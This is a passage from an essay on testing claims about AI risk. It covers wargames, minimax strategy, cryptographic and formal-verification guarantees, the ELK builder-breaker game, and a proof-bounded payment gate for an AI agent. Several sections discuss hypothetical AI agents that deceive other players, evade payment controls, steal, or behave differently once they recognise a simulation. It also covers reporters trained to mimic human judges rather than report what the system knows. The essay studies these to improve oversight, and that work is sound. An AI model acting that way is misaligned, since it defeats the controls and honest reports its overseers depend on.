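Even so, these are the best results available on whether games can predict behaviour, and they are encouraging for ordinary disputes. Role-play can also show that an unwelcome outcome is more likely than people think. In an earlier negotiation over a journal's royalties, people using unaided judgement put the chance of the contract being cancelled at 12 per cent, while 42 per cent of role-plays ended that way, and the parties did cancel it. Managers may ignore such a warning, as the planners of Midway did. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator, executives at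 a rival company, Contact Energy, played the managers of the new firms. The behaviour in the game was so unlike what they expected of the market that they disregarded it. One later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

### Games about advanced AI

RAND, which drew up the scale of attackers from OC1 to OC5, also runs a series of exercises called The Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. RAND had run 52 sessions by October 2025, and by July 2026 the series had reached Europe.

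RAND has run Robot Insurgency, an exercise about AI systems that act against people, four times. Viral Uplift, an exercise about how AI might help someone make a dangerous virus, had involved 119 participants across ten exercises by April 2026. In both, the designers supplied the premise, so the exercises can't show that AI systems could rebel or that AI could help make a virus. The players chose how to respond, including whom to warn and what to shut down, and only those choices can count as findings.

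The number of groups limits how widely such findings apply. Players in the same room influence one another, so on any one question ten exercises give ten group decisions, not 119 individual ones. Even if all ten groups made the same choice, up to 26 per cent of similar groups might choose differently, by the calculation Uchibeke applied to contest sessions. With four runs, the figure is 53 per cent.

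Pooling all 52 sessions wouldn't solve this, because they used different scenarios. Rubel gives the example of two naval games in which several ships of a new type sank. One game was meant to test the ships. In the other, umpires sank them on purpose to see how headquarters would handle the reports. Counting both games as evidence that the ships were vulnerable would treat the umpires' decision as a fact about the ships. Similarly, if officials in several AI exercises decide to disconnect data centres, what that shows depends on whether they thought of it themselves or the organisers had ruled out every other option.

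Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which players lead governments and AI companies that are competing to develop more powerful AI. In 2024 its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. They reported that races to develop AI were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. They also drew attention to how quickly AI could transform the world. The designers largely set that speed themselves, since they decided which technologies players could develop and what those technologies would do. Outsiders can learn more from the agreements, because the players chose to make them, although the designers had set the dangers in the game.

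The people who drew these conclusions had also run the games. Having seen 43 games, they were well placed to notice patterns, but they may have created some of those patterns by ruling on similar moves in similar ways. Rubel describes a related problem in a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it turned up in different games. The same senior experts attended one game after another and made the same comments each time, so their opinions came to look like repeated results. Records of each ruling and the reason for it would help to distinguish patterns in the players' choices from patterns in the facilitators' rulings.

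### Who decides what the AI does

All these games can show how people respond to a supposed AI. Their main limit is that they give no evidence of what a real one would do, because an organiser wrote the AI's behaviour beforehand or made it up during the game. If the AI in a game takes over a power station, this shows only that someone thought of the possibility.

Having a human play the AI makes it less predictable but no more realistic. Green's students could play nurses and managers because they knew what it was like to want more money or have a limited budget. Nobody knows what it is like to be an AI agent that shares notes with a thousand others. If a game written in 2025 had featured agents breaking into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer that didn't exist, the players would probably have complained that it was silly.

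The script also affects what a game shows about people. Officials may respond firmly to an AI that announces its demands but much less firmly to one that keeps doing useful work while quietly exceeding its permissions. A game that includes only the first kind of AI could make officials look better prepared than they are.

Rubel suggests a partial remedy when discussing enemy leaders, whose minds are also hard to know. Designers would write down assumptions about the leaders' personalities and influence, play the game strictly within them, and then replay it with different ones. Organisers of AI games could do the same with several versions of the AI. If players in every version wait for certainty before acting, that finding doesn't depend on any one guess about how AI will behave.

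The share of games that end in catastrophe doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because the organisers chose the starting point. A game can give underwriters a scenario to price, but they have to get its probability from another source.

### Language models as players

Organisers could instead give the AI's part to an actual AI. Nobody would then have to script its decisions. A language model could also play the same game thousands of times, so one lucky roll of the dice would no longer decide the result.

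This removes part of the limit. If a model with an ordinary assignment in the game, such as keeping a power grid running, deceives the other players to get it done, the organisers have observed the deception rather than written it into the game. Like a red team's result, this shows that the behaviour can occur in one particular system. But if the organisers tell the model to play a rogue AI, the exercise has the same limit as the one in which the company orders a copy of the payments agent to steal. The model would probably also draw on stories people have written about rogue AIs.

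A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a game. Rubel notes that human players take more risks than real commanders would, partly because no lives are at stake. Something similar may have happened with the newer Claude models, which took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after recognising that it was a simulation. A game might therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, or less dangerous if the model takes the game for a safety test and behaves well because of that.

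Running more games doesn't solve either problem. A thousand games with one model are like a thousand interviews with one person. They can measure that model's habits in that game very precisely, but they are weak evidence about other models, and even weaker evidence about the more capable ones that most AI scenarios concern.

Some organisers may want language models to replace the *human* players, since officials are expensive and busy. These games mainly provide evidence about how people respond, and that evidence would be lost unless models respond the same way. Repeating Green's experiment with models would be a natural check, but his conflicts and their outcomes have been in print for two decades and may be in a model's training data. Green excluded people who recognised a conflict, and it is much harder to tell whether a model has recognised one. A fairer test would use ongoing disputes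 and fix the list of possible decisions before anyone knows the outcome, which would also correct the weakness in Green's own lists.

### Two games for the payments company

In the third round of the payments exchange, the critic assumed that an employee would trust the agent's summary. The company can test this with a simple rigid game. Forty employees who do this kind of work each spend a simulated afternoon deciding whether to approve 30 new suppliers. One supplier is fake. Its summary looks fine, but the attached registration document shows that the business is two days old. Half of the employees see the summary first and can open the document. The others have to open the document before they can see the summary.

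Suppose 12 of the 20 employees in the first group approve the false supplier, and 4 of the 20 in the second group do. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100, so the company would have good reason to make everyone open the document first.

The employees know they are in a game and may expect a trick, so the company learns more if they miss the false supplier than if they catch it. Employees who miss it while looking for trouble would presumably miss it during ordinary work too, but those who catch it might still miss it at work. The company wrote the misleading summary itself, so the game doesn't show how often the agent would write one, and the company has to test the agent to find out.

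A second game could test whether managers would stop the agent, using the scenario of the supplier that has changed banks and the people who would really be on duty. The company would run it with different groups and three scripts. In one the agent has made an honest mistake, in another it has got round a control in order to pay on time, and in the third it is stealing. The players wouldn't know which script they had. If they argue until the bank closes in all three, the company has learned something about its managers that doesn't depend on what the agent is like.

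The company might also learn that nobody on duty has the authority to suspend the agent, or that suspending it would also stop the payroll. Those would be facts about the company, like the state agency's discovery that it had to ask for federal help. Rubel would have the organisers report them directly to the chief executive, before the finance department can edit them.

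## Formal analysis: guarantees against every attacker of a stated kind

Formal analysis can prove a claim about every attacker of a stated kind, including those nobody has imagined. A wargame can't, because its results depend on players guessing one another's next move. A good player in the role of a thief, for example, avoids whatever the finance manager expects. More games would show what particular thieves and managers do, but the next thief may think one step further.

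### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern found the problem of endless outguessing in a detective story. Sherlock Holmes leaves London by train for Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, sees him leave and can hire a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to race to Dover, he should get out at Canterbury. But Moriarty may foresee that and stop there too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on. As Sakai (2021) recounts in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, Morgenstern concluded in 1935 that no amount of knowledge could break this chain, only an arbitrary decision.

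In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved a version with numbers. The table gives Moriarty's gain, which is also Holmes's loss. If the two meet at either station, Holmes dies and Moriarty gains 100. If Holmes reaches the Continent, Moriarty loses 50. If Holmes gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, von Neumann and Morgenstern count it as a draw, because Holmes is alive but still in England.

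| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Moriarty picks Dover with probability *p*. His average gain is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover, and 100(1 − *p*) if Holmes gets out at Canterbury. Both are 40 when *p* = 0.6. With any other *p*, one of them is below 40, so 0.6 gives Moriarty the highest average gain he can guarantee.

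If Holmes picks Dover with probability *q*, Moriarty's average gain is 100*q* at Dover and 100 − 150*q* at Canterbury. These are equal when *q* = 0.4, and both are again 40. So Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of at least 40, and Holmes can hold him to 40. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every two-player game with a finite list of moves and exactly opposed interests has such a value. This is the *minimax theorem*, and the strategies that secure the value are called minimax strategies.

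The regress stops because neither man can gain by thinking further. Holmes could tell Moriarty in advance the odds he will use, and Moriarty's average payoff would still be 40 at either station. Holmes only has to hide the result of the draw. The two men still meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes is "as good as 48 % dead" when his train leaves London.

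If Holmes decides by reasoning, an equally clever opponent can repeat the reasoning, but no opponent can deduce the result of a lottery. Sakai objects that nobody of Holmes's gifts would draw lots in a life-or-death struggle that happens only once. The objection has more force if Holmes is cleverer than Moriarty. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past. If he had been certain that Moriarty would go to Dover, drawing lots would have given him an avoidable 40 per cent chance of dying. A minimax strategy protects a player who can't predict the opponent, but it doesn't exploit an opponent who is predictable.

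### What the solution depends on

The calculation works because von Neumann and Morgenstern fixed the list of moves, gave every outcome a known payoff, and made one player's gain the other's loss.

If the players may have moves that are not on the list, the solution can fail even when the arithmetic is correct, and nothing in the original table shows that a move is missing. Suppose Moriarty can telegraph an accomplice to wait at the other station. He then gains 100 whatever Holmes does, and choosing between the stations with odds of 0.4 and 0.6 no longer protects Holmes. Doyle also gave Holmes an extra move, in which he travels from Canterbury to another port, Newhaven, and still reaches the Continent. If Moriarty also loses 50 in that outcome, both men should choose each station half the time, and the value of the game drops from 40 to 25.

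Opposed interests matter because they help justify choosing a minimax strategy. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* considers a player who believes that the opponent is rational and will correctly anticipate whatever strategy the player adopts. Such a player can't expect more than the value of the game from any strategy, so minimax is at least as good as the alternatives. The argument fails with three players, or when both sides can gain, because the opponent is then no longer simply trying to make the player lose. A company can still work out the worst that a supplier could do to it, but it would be foolish to assume that every supplier is trying to do that.

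Even when the moves are fixed, unknown payoffs can prevent rational opponents from learning to predict each other through repeated play. Foster and Young (2001) proved this for some games in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*.

Their example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they don't. With a dollar at stake, both should choose at random with equal odds, and each can correctly predict the other's odds. Suppose the prizes are instead an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other values each outcome. A rational player chooses at random only if the two options are exactly equally good. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, her options are equally good only if her tastes satisfy one precise equation, and the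 chance of that is zero if tastes can vary continuously. So B almost certainly has a definite best choice, and so does A. But if both predicted well, each would know what the other was about to do, and whoever was about to lose would switch. At least one of them must therefore be predicting badly.

This argument covers players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, for any learning rule based only on observed actions. They start with a game of opposed interests in which both players must randomise in every equilibrium, then add small, private, random differences to the payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. According to the published abstract, the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

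The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of forecast. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may see stable averages, so an insurer might predict the yearly number of frauds even if no company can predict the next one. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who can inspect an opponent's workings, as an AI developer partly can. And a player who can't predict an opponent can still limit their losses. Suppose each payoff in matching pennies lies within 0.05 of 1 or −1. A player who tosses a fair coin each round will lose no more than 0.05 a round on average, whatever the opponent does. Foster and Young use this fact in their proof.

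### What a cryptographic guarantee promises

Cryptographers also avoid predicting the attacker. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. The modern form of *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Holmes's strategy meets this standard, where the key is the result of the draw.

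Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, adds that secrecy about a design discourages well-meaning researchers, who would have reported its flaws, more than it discourages a determined attacker, who has more skill, money and reason to keep looking.

A typical guarantee has the form "for every attacker within these limits, the chance of success is below this bound". The limits usually cover computing time and the number of attempts. Suppose the payments company and its bank share a secret key. The company's software calculates a 128-bit tag from each payment order and the key, and the bank rejects any order with the wrong tag. A forger succeeds by producing a valid tag for an order that the company never tagged.

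We first assume that the tags come from a table of random numbers, with one entry for each possible order. A forger who has seen a million genuine tags then knows nothing about the tag for a new order. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸, so the chance of success in *q* attempts is at most *q*/2¹²⁸. For a trillion attempts, that is about 3 in 10²⁷. The bound holds for any forger, however clever and however they adapt to rejections, which is a broader claim than even the best adaptive red team can support.

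No bank could store such a table, so real software calculates the tags with a mathematical function that depends on the key. The guarantee now needs a *hardness assumption*, which says that no attacker can solve a stated mathematical problem within stated resources. Here the problem is to tell the function from a random table. A program's *advantage* is how much more often it answers "function" when given the function than when given the table. The assumption is that no program within those resources has an advantage greater than some tiny number δ.

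The proof shows that anyone who could forge tags could also solve this problem. If a forger succeeds with probability ε against the real function, someone could build a tester from that forger.

1. The tester receives a sealed box that contains either the function with its secret key or a random table.
2. It runs the forger, gets from the box every tag that the forger asks to see, and uses the box to check the forger's attempts.
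3. If the forger succeeds, the tester answers "function". Otherwise it answers "table".

With the function in the box, the tester answers "function" with probability ε. With the table in the box, it does so with probability at most *q*/2¹²⁸. Its advantage is therefore at least ε − *q*/2¹²⁸, and by assumption that can't exceed δ. So

ε ≤ δ + *q*/2¹²⁸.

Cryptographers call such a proof a *reduction*, because it reduces solving the hard problem to carrying out the attack. It covers every forger because it uses no facts about how the forger works. It shows that forgery is about as hard as a problem that mathematicians can study separately, not that forgery is impossible. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much longer the tester takes than the forger. If the tester needed a million times as long, and the hard problem took a thousand years to solve, the proof would guarantee only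 that forgery takes at least about nine hours.

### Hardness assumptions that people tested and lost

A single success refutes a hardness assumption, as Herley's argument allows, and in October 2026 two well-known ones fell.

*3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. *All-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work produced only slight improvements to either method. Researchers therefore adopted the hypotheses that no method can lower the exponent, 2 for the first problem and 3 for the second, by any fixed amount. They then used reductions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than they are now.

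Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's Claude discovered the key algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended. Claude also checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Within days, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents.

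The practical gain is negligible so far. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the new method's fixed overhead far outweighs that saving. But the hypotheses ruled out *any* lasting reduction in the exponent, so they are false.

The evidence for them had seemed good. Both problems reduce to a third, which involves finding triangles in a network and which many researchers considered among the most reliably hard in their field. Claude's algorithm uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Experts' failures are evidence that a problem is hard, but these experts had come close to a solution without knowing it.

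Deployed encryption did not rely on these hypotheses, so losing them exposed nobody's messages or bank account. Encryption needs a problem that is vastly harder for the attacker than for the user, and a problem that takes *n*² steps isn't nearly hard enough.

Researchers had used the 3SUM hypothesis to argue that nobody could find three points on a straight line among *n* points in much less than *n*² steps. The new algorithm doesn't solve that problem any faster, but it removes that reason for thinking the problem is hard. Similarly, if someone learned to tell the bank's function from a random table, the assumption behind the company's guarantee against forgery would fail. The company would then lose the guarantee, even if nobody yet knew how to forge a tag.

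Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote that the hypotheses "were made to be tested" and explained why refuting some related hypotheses might need other techniques. One of these related hypotheses concerned satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a weaker and more widely trusted hypothesis about the same problem, again with a proof that Claude found and Lean checked. This also refuted the stronger hypothesis, because it implies the weaker one.

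A result from November comes closer to encryption in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and their security depends on problems about *module lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems, and the computation it needs grows far more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had believed possible. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm would need vastly more computation against the present standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

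An attack that takes fewer steps than another on sufficiently large problems can still take more at every size people use. Take two invented attacks on a problem of size *n*, one taking 2^(*n*/4) steps and the other 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At *n* = 1,024, the first takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the second 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At *n* = 16,384, the first takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ and the second 2²⁷⁴⁴. Only the first pair of figures matters to a bank that uses the smaller size, though the second pair is a reason to expect attacks to improve.

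The group expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improved attack will work against the standards. It still recommends moving to them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, and making each scheme easy to replace. If a combination is well designed, one false assumption isn't enough to let an attacker break it. The group also reports that Anthropic's other findings strengthened the theoretical case for lattices without the extra structure, so testing an assumption can increase confidence in it as well as destroy it.

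### Proofs of the wrong thing

A guarantee can also fail even if every hardness assumption holds. According to Böhme, a proof shows that certain properties hold within a particular model of the system if certain assumptions are met. Attackers can look for gaps in the properties, the model or the assumptions.

The best-known case is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 they proved that seL4 doesn't let one program read another's secrets unless the system's rules allow it. A few years later researchers discovered Spectre, an attack on the processors that run such software. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If this early work involves a secret, it can cause small differences in timing that an attacker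 can measure to work out the secret.

The proof covered what programs do, not how long the processor takes to do it, so Spectre didn't reveal an error in it. The obvious repair is to require that timing never depend on a secret, but Böhme points out that this is hard to state in a form a proof can use. One rule might deal with Spectre by forbidding processors to guess ahead where a secret is involved. Another might deal with Meltdown, a related attack, by stopping secrets from affecting which data a processor keeps in its cache. But processors have many other shortcuts, and designers keep inventing new ones.

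Sometimes the specification leaves out a property that people wanted. Researchers proved that the protocol behind Bitcoin keeps its records consistent and continues to add new ones, but those properties don't stop a dishonest participant from voting twice.

In other cases the stated assumptions are false. Researchers who examined two processor designs with formal security proofs identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a way to exploit each one. Programmers can also make mistakes when implementing a sound design. SHA-3, a standard method for fingerprinting data, is thought to be very secure, yet a simple programming mistake in its most widely used implementation allowed attackers to defeat it and even run their own code on a victim's machine.

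Customers are unlikely to notice such gaps. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand one of the seL4 proofs well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A buyer who hears only that the software is "formally verified" may believe it is safe from everything.

Böhme still counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built, and proposes treating each proof as one stage in a cycle. Engineers prove the system secure, attack the real system, identify which assumption, property or part of the model a successful attack exposed, correct it, and prove the result again. Each round leaves a permanent correction in a written document, unlike the usual endless exchange of attacks and defences. If the correction covers the whole class of attack, the next attacker has to find a different kind of gap. The cycle stops when nobody can find another attack, although one may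 still exist.

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, adapted this style of reasoning to AI systems that don't exist yet. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, and the system might know this when the people watching the screen did not. The problem is to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" according to what the system knows.

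The research proceeds as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter. A *breaker* describes a case in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder then changes the proposal or argues that the case couldn't occur. The breaker's case has to be plausible but needn't be likely, because the aim is a method that works in the worst case.

One counterexample recurs in many forms. People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check. On those questions, a reporter that says what the system knows and a reporter that predicts what a human would believe after looking at the cameras both get full marks. The two differ only when the cameras deceive people, which is when people need the reporter. If the builder gives the human judges better tools, the breaker can describe a reporter that predicts what judges with those tools would believe. If the builder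 rewards simpler reporters, hoping that honesty is simpler, the breaker can suppose that the system thinks so differently from people that translating its knowledge is more complicated than imitating a human judge.

The payments company has the same problem in the third round of the exchange. Suppose it trains its agent to write summaries that employees judge accurate. An agent that writes what the employees would conclude from the documents will score as well as one that writes what it knows. The two agents' summaries will differ only when a forged document fools the employees.

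The game is more disciplined than the payments exchange because the builder must state a complete proposal and the breaker must say how it fails. But it doesn't yield guarantees like those of cryptography. There is no agreed mathematical definition of what an AI system "knows", so nobody can state the theorem that a successful builder would prove. A proposal that no breaker could defeat would be promising but unproved. The players also have to judge which cases are plausible, so a breaker's success shows that a failure is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

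In early 2022 the center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem. This is some evidence that the problem is difficult but, as with 3SUM, weak evidence that no solution exists.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would bring proofs to the AI systems themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, described three components:

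- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below a stated bound.

The British government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme of this kind. The approach is attractive partly because nobody has to trust the AI system that writes the proof. A small, simple program can check each step, and whether a step is valid doesn't depend on whether the system that wrote it is honest.

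Critics accept that point but dispute the other two components. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where models leave things out and nobody can measure every starting condition. Proving that a new molecule will not hurt anyone, for example, would require a model of the human body far better than any that exists. Herley and van Oorschot had made the broader objection in 2017 that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks. seL4 supports the critics. Its model had to describe only one processor, which engineers had designed and documented, and it still left out the feature that mattered.

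Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a range of possibilities and the proof can cover all of them. Engineers can also monitor whether events stay within that range and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they don't. This is a good answer for a power grid or a factory, where engineers know roughly what can go wrong and what a safe state would be. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because there is no accepted description of all the harm conversation can do.

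Writing proofs used to take so much expert labour that few organisations could afford it, as the 200,000 lines for seL4 suggest. By late 2026 this objection to formal analysis was much weaker, because Claude could discover a major theorem and also produce a version that Lean accepts. Much larger proofs about software should therefore become affordable.

Progress on the other two components is harder to see. Mathematicians can agree on what the computer checked for the 3SUM theorem because the theorem has a short, exact statement, but there is no such statement for "The assistant will not harm its users". Proofs that are easy to produce could even make matters worse if companies publish thousands of them about specifications that nobody has read carefully. The proposal looks strongest today for software, communication protocols and machines with a narrow job, and a payments agent has a fairly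 narrow job.

### A guarantee for the payments agent

The company can put a small program, or gate, between the agent and the bank. The gate attaches the secret tag to an order only if all of these conditions hold:

- the money goes to an account on the approved list;
- the amount and supplier match a purchase record that nobody has paid yet;
- the agent's payments for the day come to no more than $50,000, unless an employee approves the excess.

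The company assumes that the agent can't alter the gate, the list or the purchase records, and that nobody can forge a tag. It assumes nothing about the agent's goals or intelligence. Because the gate is simple, a short proof shows that, under these assumptions, no agent can send money to an account off the list, and that at most $1.55 million (31 × $50,000) can leave without an employee's approval between two of the auditors' monthly checks.

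The guarantee rules out some of the critic's moves, such as the conspiracy between two AI systems in the fourth round. It covers everything that could arrive at the gate, so two agents with the same access can do no more than one. The company also no longer has to argue about whether the agent is "sufficiently capable". The critic can still ask whether $1.55 million is too much to lose, and the company can respond by lowering the daily limit. The critic can also challenge a stated assumption. After the break-ins of 2026, the assumption about what the agent can alter deserves the closest inspection.

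The specification also has gaps. A false supplier with a false purchase record can pass every check if an employee approves both. An agent could leak information through the order in which it pays bills, much as a processor can leak secrets through timing. An agent that never pays anyone satisfies all three conditions. The company could add a rule that every bill gets paid on time, but no gate can enforce that against every agent, because a gate can't make an agent act. The company would need an employee to take over any bill that is still unpaid the day before it is due.

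The company can apply the Holmes example to false suppliers. Suppose its auditor has time each week to check either new suppliers or changes to existing suppliers' bank details, but not both. A thief would gain $30,000 from an unchecked false supplier or $20,000 from an unchecked change of details, and nothing if the auditor checks the group containing the fraud. If the auditor always checks new suppliers, the thief will change bank details and take $20,000.

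The auditor should instead check new suppliers with probability *c*, chosen so that 30,000(1 − *c*) = 20,000*c*. That gives *c* = 0.6, and the thief then averages $12,000 a week with either method. The company can write this rule in a manual that the agent reads, provided that the auditor randomly chooses what to check after the week's changes are final. But if a dishonest employee can also release payments by hand, the thief has a third move. The company then has no guaranteed limit on the thief's average until it adds that move to the table and solves the game again.

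## Asking for a demonstration, and how imagined attacks turned out

The payments company could prove something about its gate because it could state three exact conditions. Most arguments about future AI lack conditions that exact. Hackers use a cruder test, which is to ask anyone who claims to have found a flaw to show it working.

### The rule and the reasons for it

Hackers have a slogan, "POC or GTFO", which rudely tells people to show a proof of concept or leave. A *proof of concept* is a working demonstration that an attack is possible, if only on a small or simplified system. However convincing the argument for a flaw, its discoverer gets no credit until somebody has made the attack work. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), lc, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, urged people who argue about AI alignment to adopt a similar rule.

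One reason is that people remember alarmists for their hits. Somebody who warns of 20 attacks and is right about ten looks like an oracle, because everybody forgets the other ten. Somebody who correctly says that an attack won't matter gets no credit, because nobody notices a company that didn't suffer a break-in. The best policy for anyone's reputation is therefore to list everything that could go wrong, which gives Herley's ratchet another push. Money pushes the same way in computer security, since neither the researchers who sell defences nor the journalists who cover them gain from hearing that an attack is harmless. (lc doesn't accuse alignment researchers of exaggerating for money, and calls the ones they have met extraordinarily sincere.)

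The most serious reason, according to lc, is that people without detailed knowledge of a system imagine attacks that wouldn't work. It is easy to describe an attack that an average engineer will believe. Newcomers are often surprised by how many of their attacks "almost" succeed. These attacks fail because the defenders had thought of them too. Chess players call a similar mistake "seeing ghosts". A player who can't analyse a complicated position imagines threats that aren't there, and loses the game while guarding against them.

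An invented conversation about fingerd, a real network program of the 1980s, shows how the rule would help. At a party, a guest tells the program's developer that the C programming language makes it easy to overwrite memory by accident, so a stranger might take over the computer by sending a message too long for the space reserved for it. The guest supposes that the message would overwrite the program's own instructions. The developer agrees to make that part of memory read-only, and both are satisfied. But overwriting the instructions was normally impossible anyway, and the real attack still works.

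In the second version, the developer asks for a demonstration. The guest spends eight weeks on it, finds that the original idea was wrong, and comes back with a sample program in which an overlong message makes the computer run code hidden in the message. They can now choose a defence against an attack they have seen work. For example, they could forbid the computer to run anything stored in the part of memory that holds the message.

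lc admits that this wouldn't have saved fingerd for long, because a cleverer attacker could have stitched an attack together from code already in the program. The lasting repair would have been to change the language or its compiler so that no message could overflow, and nobody proposes that in either version. So the rule improves the half of the skill that Yudkowsky called ordinary paranoia and does little for the harder half. Its advantage is that other people can check a working example and build on it.

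In the payments exchange, the critic could easily have demonstrated the first attack by sending a forged invoice to a copy of the agent. Getting a false supplier onto the list would have taken a little longer. But nobody can produce on request an agent that steals for its own purposes.

### Replies to the rule

A demonstration can prove that a system has a hole, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the system is secure. A list limited to demonstrated attacks will therefore leave out real ones that nobody has yet managed to carry out, while a list of speculations will include false alarms. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each would do. Waiting eight weeks for a demonstration is reasonable if the attack would cost a company some money, but reckless if it might be irreversible and could come next week. But the guest needed those weeks partly to discover that the first idea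 was wrong, so a defence built on the first day would have been wasted.

Toy cases can also mislead. Researchers have built small AI systems that learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it afterwards. Most of these systems don't reason about the people who train them, and more varied training data would fix them. People worry about a large system that behaves well in training because it understands that it is being watched, and more varied data might only give it more practice at doing so. A fix that works on the small systems may therefore fail on the large one. Toy cases can also overstate the danger, since researchers usually design them to go wrong.

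The rule is also harder for outsiders to meet, because only a few companies have the largest models and access like METR's six days inside OpenAI is rare. A sceptic who demands a demonstration on a frontier model may be asking for something only the model's owner could provide.

Some demonstrations would be as bad as the attack. One reviewer of the LessWrong post did not want to see a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested a gentler rule: demonstrate the attack or "admit you're unsure". This version seems better for future AI because it keeps undemonstrated attacks on the list but marks them as such, so an underwriter can still decide that a small chance of a huge loss deserves a defence.

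### Whether the case for AI catastrophe can be tested

The most discussed undemonstrated attack comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, and that a superintelligent system with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They also argue that people will get only one try at preventing this, because nobody could correct a system that powerful after it went wrong.

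Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that nobody can test this case. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a demonstration of a murderous superintelligence, but they ask that the theory also predict something about today's systems, much as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell others where to point a telescope tonight. The book's main chapter on misalignment instead contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research.

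Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly motives, because companies train AI to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this answer to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everybody, since any behaviour can fit a hidden motive.

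The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people trust the colleague on the basis of knowing a lot about humans who bake, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines. But the complaint behind it is serious, because if good behaviour never counts against a theory, it is hard to see what evidence would.

#### The authors' evidence

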